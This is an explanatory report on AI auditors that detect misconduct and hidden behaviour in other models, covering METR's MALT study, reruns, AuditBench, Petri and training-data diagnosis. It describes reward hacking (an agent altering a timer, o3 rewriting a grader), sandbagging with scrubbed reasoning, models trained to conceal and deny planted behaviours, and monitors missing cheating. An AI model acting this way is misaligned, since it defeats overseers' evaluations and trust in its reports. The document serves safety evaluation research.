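Detecting misconduct is harder in one respect, because the target model may have tried to hide it. The best-measured cases involve *reward hacking* and *sandbagging*. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting the task or its grading instead of doing the task as intended. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming, for example to make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is.

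METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, built a dataset called MALT to find out how reliably models detect reward hacking and sandbagging. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. METR followed up odd scores, searched for keywords and read transcripts, and found 103 in which a model had reward hacked without prompting. It found no natural examples of the more serious kinds of sandbagging.

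METR therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag, and had Claude Sonnet 4 edit its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". For comparison, people read another 1,014 transcripts and confirmed they were benign.

The review then works as follows:

1. Split each transcript into chunks, and repeat its first five messages in every chunk so that the auditor always knows what the task was.
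2. Ask the auditor for a score from 0 to 10 and a reason.
3. Set the threshold so that the auditor wrongly flags 5% of benign transcripts, which is about as many false alarms as METR's staff could check during an evaluation.

At that threshold, the best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR also reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The best results were 0.96 and 0.91, but an auditor can rank transcripts very well on average and still produce more false alarms than anyone can check.

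Access to the target's reasoning made a clear difference only for sandbagging. A model that cheats on a coding task usually leaves evidence in its code, whereas a deliberate mistake can look the same as an accidental one. The comparison is less certain for reward hacking because METR had few such transcripts with visible reasoning. Rewriting the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer or in a mixture of languages had little effect on the results.

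Future auditors may have less reasoning to review. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

The auditors sometimes missed obvious cheating. One agent was supposed to make a program run faster, but instead altered the clock so that the scorer would record a thousandth of the real running time. The agent described this as a trick in a code comment. OpenAI's o4-mini scored the transcript 0 and wrote that the agent hadn't interfered with the timers. Someone who read only that explanation would have had no reason to doubt it.

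Another weakness of the scores was that most auditors rarely gave anything between 0 and 10. If an auditor gives only 0s and 10s, moving the threshold from 3 to 7 changes nothing. Whoever runs the audit then has to change the prompt, the auditor or the number of passes to get a different balance between misses and false alarms.

### Newer auditors on the same transcripts

A year later, Hall and Thompson repeated METR's test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), using a prompt close to METR's. They did so partly because METR had relied on AI agents to read some 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. They tested two of the original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

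This is a cross-generation test because all the transcripts date from 2025 or earlier. Opus 4.8 also reviewed an older model from its own family, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Hall and Thompson have not yet examined whether auditors judge models from their own company more leniently.

| | METR, 2025 | Hall and Thompson, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, of which GPT-5 did best overall | GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
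| Reward hacking caught by the strongest auditors, at 5% false positives | 87% | Nearly all |
| Sandbagging caught by the strongest auditors, at 5% false positives | 78% | Around 80% |

The improvement on reward hacking probably isn't due to progress between generations. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a summary of the study, reports that GPT-5, one of the old auditors, caught 98% in the rerun. If that figure is right, GPT-5 did at least 11 percentage points better than it had for METR, and a newer model could have added at most two more.

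Something other than the auditor must have changed, possibly the selection of transcripts, since METR has published only 7,179 of the 10,919. METR also warned that its estimates were noisy because it had few examples of reward hacking. Whatever the reason, this test is now too easy to show whether GPT-6 Astra is a better auditor than GPT-5.

Detecting sandbagging leaves more room for improvement, but the best result barely changed. OpenTools reports a range of 71% to 81% across auditors. This may be because some transcripts don't contain enough evidence for even a stronger auditor to find. METR had warned that a sandbagging model could look just like a weaker one. The test could also overstate the newer auditors' ability, because MALT has been public since October 2025 and they may have seen parts of it in training.

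Auditors are much more likely to catch a model that cheats openly. In a case that every auditor caught, METR had asked OpenAI's o3 to build a system for solving a programming-contest problem in Rust. The model found that it shared a software library with the grader, and changed the scoring function so that every submission would pass. It then wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would accept every submission as correct. Hall and Thompson also found less obvious cases, which the auditors missed.

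All the sandbagging examples come from a model that was following instructions, and METR describes many of them as obvious. An auditor that catches 80% of these could do much worse against a model that sandbags without being instructed to and doesn't mention it.

### Why most alarms can be false

When faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber real finds, as in the engineering-requirements example. Suppose an auditor reviews 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain misconduct. If it catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it raises 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 14% of its alarms are correct.

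In general, if π is the share of transcripts that are bad, R is the recall and F is the false-positive rate:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The share of bad transcripts in MALT can't be used to estimate π, the rate of misconduct elsewhere, because METR deliberately looked for misconduct when it built the dataset.

OpenTools' summary of the rerun mentions 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. An auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate would produce that ratio if 4% of the transcripts were bad.

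Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more misconduct. A second pass gives the person running the audit another way to adjust the balance. The table continues the example of 10,000 transcripts, and assumes that the auditor's mistakes on the two passes are independent:

| Rule for flagging | Bad transcripts caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
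| One pass | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Either of two passes raises an alarm | 96 | 965 | 9% |
| Both passes raise an alarm | 64 | 25 | 72% |

Requiring both passes to agree cuts the false alarms by 95% and loses 16 real cases. This is roughly why Anthropic's code reviewer checks its findings before showing them. The gains in practice would be smaller than in the table, since a model that misreads a transcript once is likely to misread it again. Using a different model for the second pass helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

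If one suspicious chunk is enough to flag a whole transcript, longer transcripts are more likely to raise false alarms because they have more chunks. Whoever runs the auditor should therefore set the threshold using transcripts about as long as the ones under review.

### Estimating how common misconduct is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable when it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for measuring how common misconduct is. Auditors that make mistakes can still be useful for this because researchers can correct the estimated total for an auditor's error rates without knowing which individual verdicts are wrong.

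If q is the share of all transcripts that the auditor flags, then:

π = (q − F) / (R − F)

In the example, the auditor flags 575 of 10,000 transcripts, so q is 5.75%. Subtracting the 5% false positive rate leaves 0.75%, and dividing by 0.75 gives 1%, which is the correct share of bad transcripts. The formula doesn't identify which transcripts are bad.

However, this works only if the researcher knows the error rates accurately. If 1% of transcripts were bad and the true false-positive rate were 5.5%, the auditor would flag about 6.2% of the transcripts, and a researcher who assumed a 5% false-positive rate would estimate that 1.7% were bad. If the true false-positive rate were 4.5%, the estimate would be 0.3%. Even with all of MALT's 1,014 confirmed benign transcripts, the margin of error on a 5% false-positive rate is about 1.3 percentage points either way, which is larger than the 1% being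 measured. The problem is much smaller when misconduct is common: if 20% of transcripts were bad, the same half-point error would change the estimate only to 20.5%.

For rare misconduct, it is better to have people check some of the alarms. If they read a random fifth of the 575 flagged transcripts, or 115, they should find about 16 real cases. That implies about 80 real cases among all the alarms, and dividing by the 80% recall gives about 100 in total. Because the sample is random, the estimate would vary, but it would usually fall between 60 and 140. That is precise enough to distinguish a 1% rate of misconduct from a 5% rate, and the method doesn't require knowing the false-positive rate.

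The estimate still depends on recall. If the auditor catches 80% of prompted sandbagging but only 40% of the real kind, the researcher will report half the true amount. People can check for this by reading transcripts the auditor didn't flag, although they would need to read a lot of them.

Catching every case takes much more work. Even if people read all 575 alarms, they would still miss 20 bad transcripts among the 9,425 that the auditor had passed, or about one in 470. That is good enough for finding out whether a new model cheats less than the last one, but not for ruling out even a single break-in.

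### When the auditor refuses

Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept the prompt unchanged so that their results would stay comparable with METR's. As a result, they have no results for two of the most capable models available to them.

Anthropic's safeguards may have been responsible. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic used filters to screen each prompt, before it reached Fable 5, for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering. MALT includes tasks that involve finding passwords and training models, so its transcripts could easily have set off such filters.

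In Anthropic's own apps, a filtered prompt to Fable 5 got an answer from the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead of an open refusal. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* describes the same switch when people asked Fable 5 to audit smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). An audit report could therefore credit a newer model with an older one's work, unless whoever ran the audit checked the logs.

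Refusals can also distort the results, because the transcripts an auditor declines to read may be the ones most likely to contain misconduct. Suppose an auditor refuses only 200 of 10,000 transcripts, but these include 50 of the 100 that contain misconduct. If it catches 80% of the other 50, it finds 40, so its recall is 80% on the transcripts it read but 40% overall. Refused transcripts should count as unreviewed, and a person or another model needs to read them.

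## Searching for hidden behaviour

An investigator agent tries to bring out faults that may never appear in ordinary transcripts. It forms a hypothesis about the target model, chooses a tool, runs a test and revises the hypothesis, repeating this until it has something to report or uses up its budget.

### One audit from start to finish

One of the planted faults in *AuditBench* makes the target give Anthropic researchers nothing but positive feedback, while it treats everyone else normally. The target is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out about ten months later. A successful audit goes roughly like this:

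1. The agent has instructions to find the target's hidden behaviour. It starts with ordinary questions, and the target answers normally because the agent hasn't mentioned Anthropic.
2. The agent tries *user sampling*, which makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own. A helper model supplies up to 100 varied openings for the target to continue.
3. Some of the users that the target invents say they work at Anthropic. The target's training conversations included such users, so they turn up when it has to write a user's message.
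4. The agent notes this in its research log and adds a hypothesis to its list. It then poses as people from different AI labs and finds that the target favours those from Anthropic.
5. Once the agent has written 25,000 tokens, it has to cut its list to ten candidate behaviours at most. A separate model decides whether any of them matches the planted one.

With this tool, the agent found the fault in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the target and 14 of 16 audits of another. It rarely found the fault through ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped.

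The scoring in step 5 is generous because a report with one right answer and nine wrong ones counts as a success. In a real audit, an auditor would have to check all ten without knowing whether any was right.

### Anthropic's three agents

In July 2025 Anthropic described three auditing agents, which it was already using to help audit its Claude 4 models. It tested each on models with planted faults.

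| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the secret goal of a model trained to hide it | Succeeded in 13% of runs, or 42% when a further agent pooled many runs |
| Evaluation agent | Build a test for a behaviour that a researcher has named | In 88% of runs, the test separated models with the behaviour from models without it |
| Red-teaming agent | Hold hundreds of conversations in parallel and look for anything concerning | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

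The investigator had the hardest task, a game that Anthropic had earlier given to teams of human researchers. It could chat with the target, search the target's training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, it used the interpretability tools to find signs that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the target. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning, so an auditor with only black-box access would probably do worse.

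The investigator's main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel from the same starting point and had another agent combine their findings. If the runs were independent and the combining agent always recognised a right answer, the chance of success with n runs would be 1 − 0.87ⁿ, which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. The actual success rate of 42% suggests that the investigators tended to make the same mistakes, or that the combining agent sometimes discarded a right answer that only a few of them had found.

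The red-teaming agent's score also depends on people, who have to review the many potentially concerning transcripts it produces. The evaluation agent failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. Anthropic also developed the investigator on the same game it used for testing, so the 13% and 42% figures may be optimistic.

### Petri and the same auditors across generations

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that automates much of this work. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a scenario to try. The auditor model turns it into a conversation with the target, playing the users and making up the results of any tools the target calls. If a line of questioning leads nowhere, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript on a list of traits, such as deception.

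According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the judge also scores the audit itself on whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario, whether the conversation got stuck in a loop and how realistic the scenario was. When an audit finds no misbehaviour, readers should check these scores first, since the target had no opportunity to misbehave if the auditor failed to set up the scenario.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

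Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) comes closest to testing one auditor on several generations of targets. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran all 181 seed instructions once on every target, and three judge models scored the 362 transcripts for each target. Newer models did better than their predecessors on most measures, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Earlier generations much more often helped with requests about harmful drugs or terrorist attacks, or lied to users about what they had done.

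Because the auditors and seed instructions stayed the same, these scores are easier to compare than scores from separate audits. However, the two best-scoring targets were released after both auditors, so the top results come from older models auditing newer ones. Newer targets may also be better at recognising a test. Remarks about being tested were more frequent from Gemini 3 Pro than from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and much more frequent from recent Claude models than from either. Some of the apparent improvement between generations could therefore come from models behaving better because they recognise the test.

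To make the tests more realistic, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting before the target sees them. Together, these changes produced a median reduction of 47.3% in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. But they also made the opportunities for misconduct less obvious, and some targets missed them, so a target can look better behaved only because it didn't notice the opportunity.

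Another approach is to give the auditor materials from real use, such as system prompts, tool definitions and code. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tests this on audits of reward hacking. The audits' "realism win rate", which measures how hard they are to tell from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly, so the artificial setting may not have distorted that result much.

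Older models are also useful for developing tests. Anthropic suggests trying a draft seed instruction on models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily when given the opportunity. If even the older model doesn't misbehave, the scenario may not encourage misbehaviour strongly enough to be worth running on a newer one.

### AuditBench's models and tools

The 14 hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* range from flattering every user to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is inventing citations on AI safety. The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 in two ways:

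- They trained some models on 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, which had shown the behaviour in tests. In the audits, the target's system prompt tells it that it is PRISM-4.

Many of these models confessed when asked, especially those trained on documents. The researchers therefore trained them to deny the behaviour. They first used an automated attacker to extract confessions, then had another model rewrite those answers without the confessions. The milder of two training methods used only the rewritten answers. The stronger one, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training denial give 56 targets.

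Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set. Haiku 4.5 is newer than Llama 3.3, but it is one of Anthropic's small models, so this isn't a test of the strongest auditor available.

The agent could always chat with the target. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it also had one extra tool:

- *Prefilling* forces the target's answer to begin with words that the agent chooses.
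- *Text completion* has the target continue a piece of raw text outside the chat format.
- User sampling works as in the example above.
- *Scaffolded* versions of these three tools have a helper model write many varied inputs at once.
- Another tool gives the agent the results of a Petri audit.
- Five white-box tools read or change the target's activations. They include sparse autoencoder features, an activation oracle and *steering*, which adds a direction to the activations to push the target towards, for example, honesty.

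| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Unscaffolded versions of the same three | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri results | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Success rates varied widely between targets. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on document-trained models with the milder denial training, but in only 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stronger denial training. On the latter models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

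Scaffolded text completion did best overall mainly because of the document-trained models, on which it succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits, depending on the denial training. Its overall average of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on conversation-trained models. A model trained on documents about its own faults will readily write more such documents. A real older model's fault may have come from a different kind of training, so the tool's overall score is a poor guide to its success on such a model.

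White-box tools followed a similar pattern. On document-trained models with milder denial training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger denial training, they lowered it by between three and four points. They made a large difference in some cases, such as a planted scepticism towards specific laws on AI. The agent found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 audits by chatting with a document-trained target. It found it in 8 using sparse autoencoder features, which included several about AI governance and regulation, and in 14 using the activation oracle. But with scaffolded prefilling, which needs no access to the activations, it found the behaviour in 15.

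The researchers had a model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for unexpected behaviour, and it found a fault in the benchmark that nobody had planted. Some target models continued after their own answer and made up the user's reply. This happened because about 11% of the pairs in the KTO training data mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments, so earlier figures are out of date.

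An agent that reported this real fault would have scored nothing unless it also found the planted behaviour. The success rates therefore measure only how often the agent finds the planted behaviour, and leave out any other faults it finds.

### Good evidence that doesn't help the agent

The researchers also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, they put a tool's outputs into a single prompt and asked Haiku 4.5 for ten guesses. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the right answer and judged whether each output would have pointed an auditor towards it. Some tools that did well in these tests didn't help the agent, which *AuditBench* calls a "tool-to-agent gap". The second test probably makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because a clue is easier to recognise when one already knows the answer.

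In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposed some of the behaviours in document-trained models, but with the plain version the agent found them in only about 15% of audits. When the agent could prefill the target's response, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway, so prefilling made no difference.

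An agent with a noisy tool could do worse than one with no extra tool. Targets steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct they had never learned, and the agent spent its time following up these confessions. On document-trained models with the milder denial training, this lowered its performance by 11 percentage points compared with ordinary chat.

The agent could draw the wrong conclusion even with relevant evidence. One target wrote programs that contained the expected answers to impossible tests. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tried an impossible task. Another target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

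### Whether a stronger auditor would do better

A stronger auditor might well avoid some of these mistakes, particularly the misreadings. But *AuditBench* used a single investigator model, and it suggests only that the gap "may narrow as agents become more capable".

Scaffolding raised the success rate with text completion from about 35% to 58% without a stronger auditor. The helper model that wrote the varied inputs was also Haiku 4.5, so Haiku 4.5 was evidently capable of writing useful inputs, but it didn't do so when it had to decide for itself when and how to use the tool.

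There is also some evidence that a newer auditor can't make up for missing access. In the audits by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded less than 3% of the time without an NLA or the training data. Anthropic's 2025 investigator, which could search the training data, succeeded 13% of the time in a similar game. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results give no reason to assume that a newer auditor will do better with less access.

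A proper test would keep the AuditBench targets and tools and replace only the auditor, Haiku 4.5, with a stronger model. The researchers have released the models and the agent, so the main requirement would be money for the runs. The conversation-trained targets with strong denial training would be the most informative, because current tools barely help with them. If a stronger auditor also failed on these targets, the problem would probably be the tools.

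### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If the auditor has the weights from before a round of training, it can look for what the training changed instead of guessing which prompts might reveal the change. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search then selected the neurons that mattered, using the text excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly, its automatically generated labels and its effects on the model's output.

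They tried this on models with three kinds of planted fault. Some had backdoors, behaviours that appear only with a particular trigger. Some had *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. Others had picked up a trait through *subliminal learning*, from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. In each case, they aimed to find the neurons behind the trained behaviour and build a way to detect it from the weights. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so labels made for the base model can still be useful.

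They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A black-box auditor that asked such a model the obvious questions could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

The comparison needs both models' weights, and one model must have been trained from the other. A company that has fine-tuned an open-weight model can do it, and so can a developer that keeps its old checkpoints, but outsiders can't do it for a closed model. It doesn't work between generations that a developer trained separately, because a neuron in one has no counterpart in the other. It may also miss a fault that was already in the base model, since it reveals only what changed.

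An auditor that has the target's weights but not the earlier version's can instead test how easily the target learns a suspected behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small fraction of a model's parameters on plain examples of the behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn it faster than one that doesn't.

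Kane and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. Their own test prompts didn't trigger this behaviour, and only a large automated search by Transluce had found prompts that did. When they trained 5% of the parameters in an adapter, the behaviour reached 64% of its level with the whole adapter trained. Angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which the search had not found in this model, stayed at zero.

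An auditor can use the method without knowing the trigger, but needs examples of the right behaviour, or something close to it. The method also doesn't reveal the trigger. Kane and colleagues haven't measured its false-positive rate, so an auditor should treat a positive result as a reason to investigate further.

### Where searches go wrong

An agent can stop investigating once it finds a plausible explanation. When the AuditBench agent had Petri's results, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did without them. In half of those audits, the agent used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself, which it almost never raised otherwise. Giving an agent another model's findings at the start may therefore narrow its search. An auditor could let the agent investigate alone first, then show it the findings and give it time to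 check them.

The same results show that an audit depends heavily on what the auditor thinks to ask. Petri's default scenarios are mostly about high-stakes sabotage. With Petri's results, the agent was much better at finding a tendency to agree with users who were wrong (41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using chat alone), but worse at finding a bias about animal welfare (37 compared with 60). Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) similarly says that tests written by people can cover only the risks somebody has already thought of. A newer auditor may think of more, but its report still needs to list what it tried, because "no hidden behaviour found" means little without that list.

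An agent can also provoke behaviour that the target wouldn't otherwise show. Kane and colleagues built five models that behaved badly only when the system prompt suggested that nobody was checking, along with five versions without this flaw for comparison. They tried ten attacks, including forcing the first words of an answer and having the model play a character other than an assistant. The attacks brought out the bad behaviour about as often in the models without the flaw as in the flawed ones.

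An agent that attacked only a faulty model could have reported the right behaviour, but the same evidence would have implicated the sound version just as strongly. Before reporting a behaviour, an auditor should therefore run the same prompts on a comparable model that isn't under suspicion, and check whether the target still shows the behaviour without the forced wording or role-play.

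## Finding gaps in the training data

A developer usually can't tell from a model's fault alone what to change. If an older model keeps getting probability questions wrong, its training data may have contained too few of them, or too many wrong answers, and better data could fix that. To reach this conclusion, an auditor has to infer a missing skill from a pattern of failures, then infer that the skill is missing because data was absent, scarce or wrong, and either inference can be mistaken.

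### Failures with other causes

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a case at the Chinese company Baidu in which a fault in the training code looked like a problem with the data. Training a language model on more text improved its results on nearly every benchmark, but its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, fell by 47%. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because the training code had been ignoring errors on the token that marks the end of a text, so the model wasn't learning when to stop. Correcting this raised the score from 25.1 to 66.4, higher than before the extra training, without any change to the data.

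The scoring can also be at fault. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *EvalTree* that GPT-4 ranked surprisingly low on one group of sensitive requests in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. A moderation tool flagged nearly a fifth of these requests as toxic. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters preferred the toxic one 87% of the time, so models that refused did badly. An auditor who trusted the ranking might have recommended training data that made GPT-4 less safe.

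The target may also be too small to learn the skill, or the prompt may be unclear, or later training may have introduced the fault, as a reward did with OpenAI's goblins. Some cheap tests can narrow this down:

- Reword the prompt and sample many answers. If the target is right in 60 attempts out of 100, it has the skill but uses it unreliably.
- Test an earlier checkpoint, if one exists. If the fault isn't there, later training probably caused it.
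- Test a larger model trained on the same data. If it succeeds, the target's size may be the problem, although larger models also learn more from rare examples.

*Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system that retrains small models already in use, includes similar checks. Before it writes any training data, the agent confirms that a weakness is systematic rather than sampling noise, finds out what task-specific training the model has had, and considers whether more data could plausibly help.

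### From failures to training examples

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Run the target on a large set of questions and collect its failures.
2. Have the stronger model name the skill that each question needs, or the skill missing from each wrong answer, and group the questions accordingly.
3. Write new test questions for each weak group, to check that the weakness is real.
4. Select or write training examples for the groups that are still weak.
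5. Retrain the target on them.
6. Measure the result on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

Systems automate different steps. Zeng and colleagues list AutoBencher, from 2024, among the methods that build new test sets around a model's weak areas. In DataEnvGym, from the same year, agents write training data and adjust it based on how the model being trained performs.

EvalTree automates the grouping. GPT-4o mini describes the skill behind each question. The software then clusters similar descriptions and splits each cluster into smaller ones, building a tree that runs from "mathematics" down to single questions. The target's accuracy can vary a lot between branches. When GPT-4o mini was itself the target, it scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry that needs trigonometry.

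EvalTree decides which groups are weak using a binomial test, which calculates how likely so low a score would be if the target's true accuracy were at a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 40%, if the target gets 10 of 40 questions right, the chance of a score that low is about 3.5%, so the group probably is weak. If it gets 2 of 8 right, the percentage is the same, but the chance is 32%. EvalTree tests many groups without correcting for the number of tests, so some groups will look weak by luck. This is a good reason to write new questions for each group that looks weak.

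Zeng and colleagues also tested the grouping with planted weaknesses. They chose ten mathematical skills and simulated a model that answered 70% of ordinary questions correctly but only 14% of those that needed one of the ten skills. In one comparison, 71% of the questions under EvalTree's reported weaknesses needed one of these skills, and its report covered 81% of all such questions. An older method with a flat list of 20 categories covered almost all of them, but only 35% of the questions under its labels needed one of the skills. Training data written from that list would mostly have taught skills the model already had. The test is easier than a real audit, though, because the missing skills were the only cause of the simulated model's failures.

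In *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025), the auditor reads the target's answers as well as the questions. A reward model picks out answers with doubtful steps, and GPT-4o mini then identifies the missing skills from a fixed list. One target handled the geometry of an ellipse correctly but made a mistake solving the resulting equation. A method that looked for similar questions produced another ellipse problem, whereas GPT-4o mini's diagnosis led to practice in solving equations.

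These diagnoses are far from certain. When He and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to check its own labels, it judged 70% of them correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the same labeling task, named 43% of the skills that GPT-4o mini had named. Some of the disagreement arises because the long list of skills has overlapping entries, such as "number theory" and "prime number theory", but one model's label still isn't enough evidence for an auditor to report a missing skill.

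### The retraining test

The best test of a diagnosis is to retrain one copy of the target model on data chosen to fill the diagnosed gap and another copy on the same amount of untargeted data. Almost any extra training can improve a model, so improvement over the original alone is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right.

In this invented example, the auditor believes that the target was trained on too few probability questions. The auditor writes 2,000 probability questions with answers and, for comparison, 2,000 on mixed mathematical topics. The table shows two possible sets of results on 1,000 new probability questions.

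| Target | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 40% | 40% |
| Retrained on mixed questions | 44% | 53% |
| Retrained on probability questions | 55% | 55% |

In both results, the targeted data raises the score by 15 points. In result A, 11 of those points depend on the choice of topic, which supports the diagnosis. In result B, only 2 do, and with 1,000 questions a difference of 2 points could easily be chance. The target in result B gained mostly from something that both sets of data share.

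The training sets most likely have the auditor's answers in common. Through *distillation*, a weaker model trained on a stronger model's solutions can pick up its layout, its habit of checking each step and some of its general ability, whatever the topic. This may be a good way to improve the target, but the improvement isn't evidence that the auditor found a gap. Copied answers can also pass on the auditor's own traits.

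Using equal amounts of data written by the same auditor controls for much of this, but it doesn't rule out that the auditor simply taught probability well to a model that had already seen plenty of it. A stricter version takes the answers from an outside source, such as a textbook, or from the target's own attempts after a program has checked them. The test questions should also come from outside the auditor, because an auditor that writes both the training and test questions may give them the same style.

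Zeng and colleagues ran a small version of the test on Llama 3.1 8B, which came out in the same month as GPT-4o mini. They trained each copy of the model on 128 examples, with questions and answers written by GPT-4o mini. Examples based on weaknesses found with EvalTree raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 48.7% to 52.4%, about two and a half times the gain from general mathematics examples. They also tested DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, which is slightly older than GPT-4o mini. The targeted examples raised its score on a data-science coding benchmark from 29.2% to 36.9%.

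The 128 examples probably helped Llama use skills it already had. It is hard to believe that so few examples supplied knowledge missing from all of its training data.

He and colleagues used about 9,500 question-and-answer pairs for each copy. These are their results for Llama 3.2 3B, which is weaker than GPT-4o mini but about two months newer:

| Training data | MATH | Average of nine maths scores |
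|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 30.5 |
| Untargeted | 45.2 | 31.7 |
| Selected for similarity to failed questions | 46.0 | 32.8 |
| Selected for missing skills | 51.5 | 36.5 |
| Written to resemble failed questions | 48.8 | 33.0 |
| Written for missing skills | 50.2 | 37.2 |

The two selected sets give the cleanest comparison because both draw on the same pool of questions and answers. Selecting by missing skill led to a MATH score 5.5 points higher. For another target model, Qwen2.5-3B, the difference was only 0.9 points, which may be noise.

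The selected questions came from the MATH training set, which He and colleagues assume the target models had already seen. If so, the data wasn't missing. It may have been too small a share of what the models trained on, or they may have failed to learn it for some other reason. A successful retraining test shows that more of this data helps now, which is all a developer needs to fix the model, but it doesn't show what went wrong originally.

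Many of the missing skills were also the same across targets, with equation-solving near the top. A useful test would be to train one target on the data chosen for another. If that worked equally well, diagnosing each target separately would have added little to the general advice that small models need more algebra.

Li and colleagues report a larger improvement on a model that could hardly do competition mathematics. They found that it failed on particular combinations of operations, such as tracking several constraints while handling special cases, and they sampled more training examples of those combinations. Given 128 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems, the model solved none before this training and solved 8 (26.7%) at least once after it. Because the comparison is with the model before training, the gain includes any improvement that ordinary maths practice would have produced.

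### Agents that choose the data

More recent auditors handle the whole process themselves. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on improving Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open-weight model without chat training. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each could study the model's failures, build training data, see how the retrained model performed and try again, within limits of 16 hours and $500 in training costs.

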